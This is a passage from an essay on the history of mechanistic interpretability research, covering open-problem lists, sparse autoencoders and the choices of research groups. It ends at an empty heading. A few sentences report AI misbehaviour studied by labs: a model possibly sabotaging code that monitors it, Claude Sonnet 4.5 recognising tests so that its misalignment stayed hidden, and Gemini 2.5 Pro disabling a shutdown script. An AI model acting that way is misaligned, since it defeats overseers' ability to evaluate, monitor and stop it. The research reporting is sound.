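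Most of the later attempts to bring the two groups together came from the academic side. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with the approaches there. BlackboxNLP's organisers then included researchers from both groups in a panel on mechanistic interpretability at their 2023 workshop. Nanda conceded there that his community had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised NLP tracks. One obstacle was the ACL's preprint policy, which restricted when authors could post a paper before review. This seriously deterred a community used to posting results the same day. The ACL has since dropped the policy.

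The mechanistic community preferred to hold its own meetings, beginning with the ICML workshop of 2024. The organisers of the second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, tried to be inclusive. They accepted papers of four or nine pages, including papers under review at the main conference, and took "an expansive view" of what would advance the field (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). ICML (2026) included a third in its programme, in Seoul that July. It was also non-archival, so researchers could present unfinished work and still publish it elsewhere, which is closer to the forums' habits than to those of an ordinary conference.

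The two communities now study many of the same subjects. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the method that Anthropic's thread made popular. Mechanistic researchers have adopted causal tests and some tools from linguistics, and long-standing NLP researchers often speak at their meetings.

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that NLP researchers were increasingly calling their own work mechanistic, partly because the word attracted students and funders. A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judged that academia had not broadly adopted the term. Both can be right, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka surveyed all of explainable AI, while Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote about research on language models, where the word's appeal was strongest.

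The divide has narrowed more in what people study than in where they meet or what they read first. The two workshops still run separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides for newcomers often started their history of the field in 2021 or 2022, when Anthropic's first papers on transformers came out. A student who learned the subject from one of these guides would have had little reason to look for earlier work.

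## Published lists of open problems

A student who had worked through one of those guides still needed a question to work on. Papers don't help much, because they report questions their writers have already answered. Their closing lines about future work tend to be vague, partly because the writers may want the best follow-up for themselves. Someone who publishes a list of open problems claims that each one is unanswered, that the answer is worth having, and that the reader could make progress on it. Mathematicians have published such lists for more than a century.

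Any of these claims can be wrong, and beginners are the least able to check them. A list therefore influences beginners more than experts, as in Morris and Shin's model. All its readers also see the same problems, so a student who picks one can expect others in the field to recognise it more readily than a question she thought up alone.

### Nanda's 200 problems

Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is a series of 11 posts for people new to the field. It has an introduction, a guide to the background skills, and one post for each of nine categories of problems. In each category post, Nanda explains why he cares about the area, gives advice, warns of common mistakes, recommends reading and lists the problems. The introduction has a score of 108 on LessWrong and the category posts have between 13 and 40, so the introduction probably had many more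 readers than the lists of problems.

The title undercounts. A searchable version of the list, which a reader called Kunvar made on the document site Coda, numbers 339 problems. Nanda graded them by difficulty:

- **A:** a good beginner problem that takes a few days to two weeks, after some preparation.
- **B:** a substantial project that a beginner can attempt, taking at least several weeks.
- **C:** a harder or vaguer project, possibly two to three months of an intern's time.
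- **D:** an ambitious idea that the reader would first have to turn into a plan.

Nanda warned that the time estimates in particular were rough guesses. In the Coda version, 64 problems are graded A, 169 B, 91 C and 15 D. Where he gave a range, such as B–C, that version keeps only one grade, usually the easier one.

| Category | Problems | Graded A or B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 22 | What does a single neuron in a one-layer model do? |
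| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 25 | How does a model turn "Katy Johnson" into an email address? |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 21 | How does a small network sort a list? |
| Superposition | 45 | 21 | How does an attention head fit 50,000 possible tokens into 64 dimensions? |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 29 | Why does a model learn five-digit addition one digit at a time? |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 43 | When does activation patching mislead? |
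| Image models | 18 | 8 | Can a person write a curve detector by hand that also handles colour? |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 7 | How does a small network play Pong? |
| Learned features | 63 | 57 | Does some neuron respond to LaTeX commands? |

Nanda also supplied many of the tools. His software library TransformerLens loads a model like GPT-2 and lets the user read and change its internal states with a few lines of code. His website Neuroscope shows the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several models. He added a glossary and pointed readers to two Discord servers where they might find collaborators. A few entries ask readers to improve these tools, for example by fixing open issues in TransformerLens. In Granovetter's terms, all this lowers the threshold for joining, and Nanda tried to lower it further by telling readers that a failed project was still a big win if they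 learned a lot from it.

In March 2023, a reader named Jay Bailey put the problems into a table, which he announced in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* (2023). He wanted to see them all in one place and sort them by difficulty. The table has one column for finished work and another for what people are working on. Bailey asked people to date their claims so that others could tell a recent one from one made two years ago. He approved additions by hand.

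A beginners' list needs something like this because its readers may duplicate each other's work without knowing it. If 100 readers each choose one of the 339 problems at random, about 15 of the 4,950 possible pairs of readers will choose the same problem. If all 100 follow the grades and choose at random among the 64 easiest, about 77 pairs will. The grades help beginners start, but they also send them to the same small set of problems.

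The list coordinated its readers loosely, spreading them over hundreds of questions but encouraging them to use the same library, the same vocabulary and the same few small models, so that one student could read another's code. The Circuits thread had similarly given contributors different families of neurons to study in one network.

### One problem, from entry to result

Problem 2.2 is to explain how a language model continues common sequences, such as following "1 2 3 4" with "5" and "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday". Nanda rated its difficulty B. A student could first check that GPT-2 Small does this reliably, then use activation patching between prompts with different sequences to find which attention heads matter.

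A hackathon participant worked on the problem and wrote in the list's Coda version that several kinds of sequence seemed to rely on the same attention head, head 1 in layer 9, which output the next member of the sequence. The participant called the work "rushed and crude" and hoped to continue it.

The fuller answer to this question from a beginners' list came from elsewhere. Bailey's table, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, links to a LessWrong post about how GPT-2 Small handles time and to a December 2023 paper that extended that work. The paper describes the successor heads that Anthropic's team re-examined in its September 2024 update.

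But the table lists the post and the paper as "related work", and nothing in the entry shows that either began with Nanda's list. People who study GPT-2 Small are quite likely to notice on their own that it can count. It is safer to credit the list for the hackathon project than for the paper.

### Counting the uptake

In July 2023, a user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, opened a market on what share of the list would have results by 2025. According to Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), 12 problems already had work when it opened. At one point before the market closed, traders put the final share at 23%, or about 46 problems. In January 2025 its creator counted 29 and resolved the market at 14%. The sums bet were tiny, so the 23% is weak evidence of what well-informed people expected.

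The creator calculated the percentage out of 200, the number in the title, but dividing by the 339 numbered problems gives less than 9%. The pace also slowed, with 12 problems in the first seven months and 17 in the next 17 months.

The market counted a problem as "solved", the word in its title, if the tables listed any existing work on it, and some of that work falls well short of a solution. For one problem about subtraction, a student linked a course project and called it a partial solution. Another entry lists a paper that "may tackle" the question, and a third notes that one researcher thinks the answer is yes. Bailey's table also lists the same explanation of addition under two problems, one about a small network trained only to add and the other in a group about larger models. The rule also counted papers that researchers would have written anyway, so 29 may be too high a measure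 of the list's effect.

The count may also be too low. People had to report their own work and wait for approval, and those who failed or moved to a related question had little reason to report it. Many entries can never be finished, including several that just invite the reader to "choose your own adventure".

A single row can also represent a longer line of work. Under the problem of taking the larger of two numbers, the table links a notebook from July 2023 and an early attempt to prove results about such a network in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The same task, extended to longer lists, appears in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which a commenter later recommended to other researchers as a test case. The market would count all this work the same as an abandoned notebook.

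The sign-ups are better evidence of the list's influence, because people wrote them in response to it. One student planned a bachelor's thesis around a problem about a network that plays Othello. A participant in an AI safety course run by BlueDot took on the problem of how models close brackets. In April 2023, a group that wanted to study a reinforcement learning method set up a Discord channel and advertised it in the table. These people used the list as Nanda intended, although most of them never reported a result in the table.

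Few entries on a list of 339 are likely to attract a finished project. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper describes a much narrower approach. He trained two small networks, one to classify handwritten digits and the other to classify pairs of numbers, on labels produced by secret rules, and challenged readers to work out the rules. Researchers solved both within months, though for the second they explained how the network worked without recovering Casper's rule. Because Casper knew the answers, researchers had a clear target and he could judge their results. But the rules were already known to him, whereas a good answer to one of Nanda's questions would have been new to everyone.

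### Lists for experts and funders

Later lists were mostly aimed at more experienced readers. In mid-2024, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published 45 project ideas that its interpretability team liked but had no time to pursue. Apollo said that Nanda's list had been "very useful for people breaking into the field" but no longer reflected the frontier.

The review by Sharkey and colleagues, a January 2025 preprint, has 29 authors, six of them from Apollo. They wrote it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. Its three parts cover methods and foundations, applications, and the social and political questions around them. Sharkey and colleagues describe their subject as the problems "the field may benefit from prioritizing". The review could help a funder decide what to support, but it would offer little to a student looking for a two-week project.

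Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025) around the start of December. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The post accompanied the team's announcement that it was giving up the goal of near-complete understanding for more practical work. Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

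The Google DeepMind team started from uses and worked back to research questions. For example, if a model introduces a security hole into the code that monitors it, the developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because they should respond very differently to each. The team therefore wants better ways to find out what drove a particular action, and lists this as a research area along with monitors that use little compute, automated interpretability and several others.

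Some of its suggestions include specific methods. To find out which sentences matter in a model's written reasoning, a researcher can cut the text just before a sentence, let the model finish it 100 times, then do the same from just after the sentence. If the model reaches the right answer in 40 runs from the first point and 85 from the second, that sentence probably mattered a great deal, and the researcher can study it more closely. The post doesn't grade problems by difficulty, but it lists papers to build on and warns of competition from simpler methods. For instance, using a model's internal states to improve its training has to work better than just collecting better data.

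DeepMind's team also says that one of its topics may be out of reach for now. Some experimental models reason in lists of numbers that people cannot read, and the team thinks finding a way to translate them is urgent. But it doesn't know which of today's models resemble the ones that will matter, so it expects little useful work on the problem yet.

| List | Written by | Intended readers | How specific | Link to money or a position |
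|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, 2022 | One researcher, with feedback from about 20 others | Beginners | 339 problems with time estimates | None, apart from advice on finding a mentor |
| Apollo, 2024 | One organisation's interpretability team | People who know current methods | 45 project ideas | An offer to talk about them |
| *MATS Applications*, 2025 | Nanda | Applicants to his training group | Research areas and possible directions | A supervised place on the programme |
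| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits | Researchers and funders | Broad questions | Written for Schmidt Sciences |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Nanda's team | Interpretability researchers concerned about AGI | Research areas with example papers | None |

Of these lists, *MATS Applications*, which Nanda wrote in early 2025, gives its readers the strongest reason to follow it. He was choosing people to supervise that summer and told them which topics excited him, beginning with models that produce long chains of reasoning. He invited other readers to use the list too, but applicants had an obvious reason to choose one of his topics. That raises the coordination motive in Morris and Shin's model.

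Schmidt Sciences could have a similar effect on a larger scale if it funded work on the problems it had asked Sharkey and colleagues to identify. Researchers would then have to weigh their own judgement about what to work on against their chances of a grant. But the review is not a call for proposals, and Schmidt Sciences may have commissioned it only to understand the field before spending money on it.

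### Age, ease and taste

Nanda's list quickly went out of date. Ten months after he posted it, Anthropic's paper on readable features in a one-layer transformer drew attention to sparse autoencoders, which the list does not discuss. In the comments on Apollo's post, Nanda agreed that his list was "SO out of date" and admitted that he had been putting off a new version. A reader suggested a notice at the top, and in July 2024, 19 months after publishing the list, Nanda added one saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on.

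People kept using the list. Bailey's table has new sign-ups from January, April and May 2025. The April one is for five-digit addition, for which the table already linked an explanation. A list stays easy to find after its author has lost faith in it, and its main readers are beginners, who are the least likely to know this. The notice is on the posts, so someone who arrives through the table may never see it.

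Entries that depended on a particular tool became outdated faster than the rest. Twelve involve exploring neurons with Neuroscope, and within months OpenAI had released a tool that Nanda himself considered better. Ten entries involve comparing two models, for example before and after additional training, to see what changed inside. This kind of work, called "model diffing", was still on the DeepMind team's list three years later.

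Lists in journals also age before they are published. Sharkey and colleagues published theirs in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, eight months after the preprint. If a list goes out of date as quickly as Nanda's did, eight months is over a third of its useful life, although broad questions should last longer than project ideas.

The criticism that lists favour easy questions applies to Nanda's, and he would probably agree. He chose problems on which he thought beginners could make progress, and said he had left out many important ones that were less concrete. About two thirds of the entries are rated A or B for difficulty.

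The problems people took up leaned even further towards easy work. In Bailey's table, at least nine of the 33 algorithmic problems have linked results, including four of the seven graded as beginner problems. Six of the 38 problems about circuits in real language models have linked results, and none of the 23 about toy language models do. Nanda had described the algorithmic problems as easier but also less useful, and recommended them mainly for practice. The list taught people to do research roughly as he wanted, but it did much less to steer them towards the questions he thought most important.

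Nanda acknowledged that the list reflected his taste. He starred the problems that excited him and said he judged this "entirely subjectively". Many entries build on his research or use his software. Readers who disagreed with the stars could ignore them, but beginners did not know enough to judge them.

The later lists are less independent than their number suggests. Nanda wrote or helped to write four of the five in the table above. Sharkey and Casper gave feedback on the 2022 list and wrote the 2025 one with 27 others. A newcomer who finds the same topic on three lists may count three separate judgements in its favour, when the same few people may have repeated one opinion. Morris, Shin and Tong worried about this kind of shared error. The overlap also has an innocent explanation, since few people in a small field know it well enough to write such a list.

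Posting a list on a forum lets other researchers respond to it. Apollo named the person proposing the idea beside some entries, and other researchers began correcting entries in the comments. One commenter had already trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of InceptionV1, the network studied in the Circuits thread, so that part of the list was out of date when it appeared. Another had checked whether an autoencoder trained on GPT-4 had features pointing in opposite directions, and had found only 286 strongly opposed features among about 256,000. A third doubted that two explanations Apollo wanted to tell apart were different. Because of these comments, some readers could rule out a project before spending a week on it.

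## Sparse autoencoders: a field moves toward one method and partly away

Nanda's list went out of date so quickly mainly because of sparse autoencoders. In 2024 many of the field's best-known researchers were building them, but by March 2025 some of those researchers were warning that the field had put too much work into the method. This is the clearest case for asking whether a famous result misled researchers or just showed them something worth trying.

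### How the method works

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published on its thread in September 2022, explored how superposition lets a network store more features than it has neurons. The features' directions overlap, so this works only if few features are active at once. If real models do the same, researchers can look for a set of directions, called a dictionary, where adding up a few of them reproduces any internal state of the model.

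Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with a very small network. Let x be the list of activations in one layer of the model. The autoencoder computes a list of coefficients c, one for each feature, and then a reconstruction x̂:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is the direction of one feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. M has more rows than x has entries, for example twice as many. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

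L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients. Penalising that sum pushes most coefficients to zero, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of each row of M at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the rows to compensate.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model uses three features, for legal text, French and apostrophes. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron's output depends on all three features, so it is hard to interpret on its own. When only the legal-text feature is active, with strength 2, the activations are x = (2, 0). With b = 0, Mx is (2, −1, −1), and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, giving c = (2, 0, 0). The only nonzero entry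 in c is the one for legal text, and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0).

If the text is both legal and French, with each feature at strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73) and c = (1, 1, 0). The autoencoder picks the right features but at half their true strength, and the squared error is 1. This is why the method needs features that rarely occur together.

The penalty also makes training understate every feature a little. In the legal text example, with α = 0.5, a coefficient of 2 gives no error and a penalty of 1, so the loss is 1. If training lowers the offset to −0.25, the coefficient falls to 1.75, the error rises to about 0.06 and the penalty falls to 0.875, so the loss falls to about 0.94. Much of the work of 2024 went into removing this "shrinkage".

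### Two papers within weeks

Cunningham and colleagues, from EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and a Bristol safety group, posted their paper in September 2023. They had trained autoencoders on two small language models and needed a way to judge thousands of features. They used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published that year. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, which a model then uses to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

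In the early layers, the sparse autoencoder features scored much better on average than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The comparison covered only methods that find features without labelled examples, so it left out simple classifiers trained to detect a particular concept. Such classifiers later posed the most serious challenge to the method.

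On 4 October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues), which applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. The two groups had some contact, since Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper.

It is hard to say how much the thread itself added. Its 2022 paper gave both groups the problem they worked on, and Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the idea of superposition, but the method came from elsewhere. Neuroscientists had worked on sparse dictionaries in the 1990s, others had applied them to a language model in 2021, and Cunningham and colleagues built on an interim report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had posted on the Alignment Forum in 2022. If Anthropic had published nothing in October 2023, researchers would still have had the method, a successful test on real models and public code.

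They might have paid less attention, though. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, credit both papers with starting the later work, but their timeline of designs begins with Anthropic's and omits the one posted weeks earlier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also dates its own autoencoder work from *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic probably brought the method more readers and made them more confident that others were reading the same thing, but the two papers appeared too close together to measure the difference.

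### The rush of 2024

The team at Google DeepMind soon made the method its main focus. Its two main goals that April were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the autoencoders themselves (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). The team borrowed the update's format, a set of short notes that were not ready to be papers, from Anthropic's monthly updates. In May, Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

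Kantamneni and colleagues list eight designs of sparse autoencoder between October 2023 and December 2024, six of which came out in about three months, from 26 April to 31 July 2024. Most changed how the autoencoder decides which features to use:

- Gated autoencoders separate the question of whether a feature is present from the question of how strong it is.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and ignores anything below it.
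- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for every input.
- BatchTopK shares that allowance across a batch of inputs, so that a complicated sentence can use more features than a simple one.

Matryoshka, the last on the list, trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. It aims partly to reduce "absorption", in which a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. An "animal" feature might fail to activate on "dog" because the "dog" feature already implies an animal, so an inactive "animal" feature doesn't show that the text mentions no animal.

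Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A group in China released Llama Scope, with millions of features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. People without the computing power to train an autoencoder could then download one.

The fullest count of papers comes from Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They searched up to 12 October 2026 and kept 138 studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. They warn against reading this as a growth curve because they date each study by its final version. A 2024 preprint that a conference accepted in 2025 counts for 2025, so the increase started earlier than the figures suggest.

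Designers mostly compared autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. That was easy to measure, but nobody knows a real model's true features, so nobody could check whether a better reconstruction matched them more closely. That check is possible on artificial data, where the true features are known. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on data made from 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50.

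### The comparison with simple probes

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether probes (classifiers trained on internal states) work better when they read an autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. They expected some advantage, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, all applied to the raw activations.

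To avoid choosing the best method with hindsight, Kantamneni and colleagues also simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then scores it on fresh data. They compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the available methods. Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose the autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and having it available made the final scores slightly worse. It gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong.

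One failure was easy to trace. A feature for the phrase "living room" separated the English examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature had learned the English phrase and did not respond to the French one.

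These results contradicted an October 2024 note on Anthropic's thread, which had reported that probes built on features slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Anthropic had used one dataset and combined information from all the words of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also combined information from all the words, the autoencoder's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still using only the last word. Once those probes could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

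The newer of the eight designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of better reconstruction had brought very little improvement on these tasks. The team wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that its results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post and that reconstruction error might be a poor guide to usefulness.

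### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a single task that mattered more for safety. They trained probes to recognise prompts from users with harmful intentions, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets. The test included jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) that were absent from the training data, and harmful-looking prompts with an innocent purpose, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters.

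An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar examples. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not fit its training data, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little chat, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did significantly worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

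The autoencoders did help the team clean up the training data, because their features showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues admitted that the cleanup favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the accidental difference. They decided to give autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them, but did not call them useless.

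In the discussion under the post, Sam Marks, who had used autoencoder features to remove a bias from a classifier, disputed the inference. He thought that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment tested a different question, whether interpretable classifiers are more robust. He argued that if a plain classifier is enough for a task, researchers should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary there. He also conceded that one of his showcase tasks was easier than he had thought, because deleting gendered words worked well too.

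Marks is right that a failed probe does not prove that the features are wrong. But Google DeepMind's team based its decision on several things, including other failed applications and known defects such as absorption. One of its researchers replied that losing narrowly would have been acceptable, but a wide gap suggested that the autoencoders had missed the relevant concept or that the model lacked it.

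Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 with the team's list of research areas, turned this judgement into a general policy. The team had given up on complete reverse engineering and recommended that researchers measure their progress on a concrete task, start with the simplest method, and develop a new one only when the simple ones fail. The team also wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction, and that it had learned little about the central question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

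Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal state, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not beat it.

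In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority. The model then always complied, and the team didn't need to examine its internals.

The post called on others in industry and universities to join. It described ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and did not ask anyone to stop it. But it said a newcomer could make a difference much more easily by studying reasoning models than autoencoders, because so many people had already worked on autoencoders.

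### Autoencoders after the reversal

Researchers publishing in the thread that had made autoencoders famous kept using them. In June 2026, Anthropic called them a valuable tool for finding out what is behind worrying behaviour in its models, but complained that many features were "boring" because they tracked grammar or particular words.

Anthropic described a more serious problem in the previous month's update. Two features both responded to the colour green and looked almost the same by the usual checks, which are the texts that activate a feature most and the words it makes more likely. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes for green in web pages.

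Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked one of its Claude models to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the activating texts, the usual way to describe a feature. That is barely better than guessing, though the groups were deliberately difficult. The score improved to 0.381 with information about which later features each one feeds into, and to 0.355 with all the information together.

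Researchers also kept releasing new autoencoders, some of them from the team that had given them lower priority. Neuronpedia announced Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026 and further autoencoders in May and June. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, studies mainly about dictionary design fell from 12 in 2025 to 10 in 2026, while those on speech, images and other media rose from 1 to 11. The rise in media studies accounts for most of the increase in the total number of studies between the two years.

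Researchers have also pursued alternatives to sparse autoencoders. Some have gone back to neurons, which Arora and colleagues argued in January 2026 are good enough for describing circuits. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse coding, an older technique that computes the best coefficients separately for each input instead of relying on one trained encoder. In a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two worked at different layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had random parts.

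Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a supervised probe when researchers know what they are looking for, and an autoencoder when they want to discover things they had not thought of. Google DeepMind reached a similar view. Its researchers had used autoencoders to discover that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or place, which nobody had set out to find.

### Herding or exploration

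Researchers are herding when they take up a line of work because others are doing it, to a greater extent than its merits justify. A more charitable explanation is that they made a reasonable bet on a promising method and cut back when the results disappointed them. Either could produce a rush followed by a partial retreat, but the details would differ.

| | Herding on a public signal | Reasonable exploration |
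|---|---|---|
| Timing | People join soon after a famous result, however strong its evidence | People join when there is good evidence or a new tool, and leave when tests go badly |
| Diversity of methods | Most work produces variations on one design, and rivals lose people | Groups keep testing rivals alongside the new method |
| Speed of correction | Doubts stay private until someone prominent voices them, and then many leave at once | Critical tests follow soon after they become possible, and people drop only the uses that failed |

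The timing is consistent with either the outlet or the evidence and tools having drawn researchers to sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues' 2022 forum report did not start a rush, while Anthropic's paper, published on a far better-known outlet, came just before one. But the forum report was interim, and evidence from real language models came only in 2023, within a few months of both Anthropic's paper and the automated scoring that let researchers check thousands of features with little manual work.

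The strongest case for herding is the lack of diversity in the work. Six autoencoder designs appeared in three months, mostly judged by the same measure. The designs were also less independent than they seem, since Nanda co-wrote the papers on four of the eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues list. By February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could find only two earlier studies showing that autoencoders did not help on a practical task, and few showing that they did.

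Some private evidence also received little public attention. A commenter on Google DeepMind's negative results recalled comparing simple directions in a 2023 MATS project and finding that the difference between two class averages worked very well. That result ended up as one figure in a larger paper. Morris and Shin had warned that a public signal can lead people to neglect private evidence in this way. Nobody has counted how many people worked on probes, steering and other rival methods in 2024, so the share of the field that moved to autoencoders is unknown.

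The correction began about a year after Anthropic's paper, with the two earlier negative studies, and the large comparisons came 16 and 17 months after the paper. Kantamneni and colleagues needed trained autoencoders for mid-sized models, and Llama Scope had been out for only four months when they published. But probing is an old method that takes little compute, so someone could have run a smaller comparison in 2023. NLP researchers had already learned the value of good baselines. Google DeepMind's team said it would have learned faster if it had worked on a practical task from the beginning.

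Events after March 2025 count against herding. If most people had been using autoencoders because prominent teams did, many should have stopped when a prominent team changed its mind, but researchers kept publishing papers on them. This is partly due to delay, since studies published in 2026 may have begun much earlier. Some researchers also may not have heard about the team's change of mind. Lamsiyah and colleagues' bibliography includes Kantamneni and colleagues' paper but neither of Google DeepMind's posts, which appeared on forums that many NLP researchers do not read.

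On balance, the move to autoencoders looks like a reasonable bet, since a method that promised to untangle superposition deserved a year of work from several teams. The herding was mainly in how researchers judged autoencoders. Too many designs competed on a measure that nobody had connected to anything useful, and the first groups to test that connection found it weak.

Researchers could follow Google DeepMind's public call for pragmatic work just as uncritically, but they can at least check it by testing whether a method beats the simple alternative on a chosen task. Anthropic's team still relies on features, so a student entering the field in 2026 gets different advice from its two best-known groups and has more reason to run the comparison herself.

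## Evidence that focal points cause growth

Many of the people who quickly took up sparse autoencoders already worked on interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to Anthropic's October 2023 paper, and at least four came from Anthropic or Google DeepMind's existing team. A famous paper can redirect such people without bringing anyone new into the field. To tell whether the outlets also made the field larger, one would need to know how many people would work on interpretability today if Distill had never run the Circuits thread, Anthropic had sent its papers to conferences, and Nanda had not published his list.

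### Other causes of growth

At least four other things that attract researchers grew in the same years. Language models became much stronger, which drew more interest to them. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the computational linguistics conferences, but within a few years language models were at the centre of machine learning. AI companies hired interpretability teams, so students could hope for a job. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute gave grants. Companies released the weights of better models, from GPT-2 to Llama and Gemma, so students could examine a real language model without working for its developer. Each of these is a confounder, because it could have caused growth that an observer might credit to the outlets.

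The confounders, funding and hiring, also depend partly on the outlets. A grantmaker who reads *Zoom In* may decide to fund the field, and a company may start a team after seeing Anthropic's results. An analyst who compared only periods with equal grants and hiring would then remove some of the effect she wanted to measure. The confounders also affect the outlets, since Anthropic's thread exists because the company pays people to write it.

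Interpretability grew in the older academic community without Distill or Anthropic, but that community also had a focal point, the BlackboxNLP workshop.

### Evidence from inside the field

There appears to be no causal study of how much the outlets contributed to the growth of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history gives the order of events and the participants' reasons, but it cannot show what would have happened without the outlets. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on interpretability that fits none of its other categories. This estimate covers one category at one time, so it does not measure growth. The sign-ups for Nanda's problems show that some people used his list, but many of them may already have been entering the field.

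A survey of how newcomers found the field would give only limited evidence that focal points cause growth. Suppose 60 out of 100 say they discovered it through Anthropic's thread. Some of them would have discovered it a month later from a lecture or a friend, but they can't know whether they would have. The survey would also miss everyone who read the thread, was put off by it and went to work on something else.

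Counting papers that use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" would also mislead. NLP researchers have adopted the label for work they were already doing, so the count would rise even if no new researchers had joined the field.

### An event study of one release

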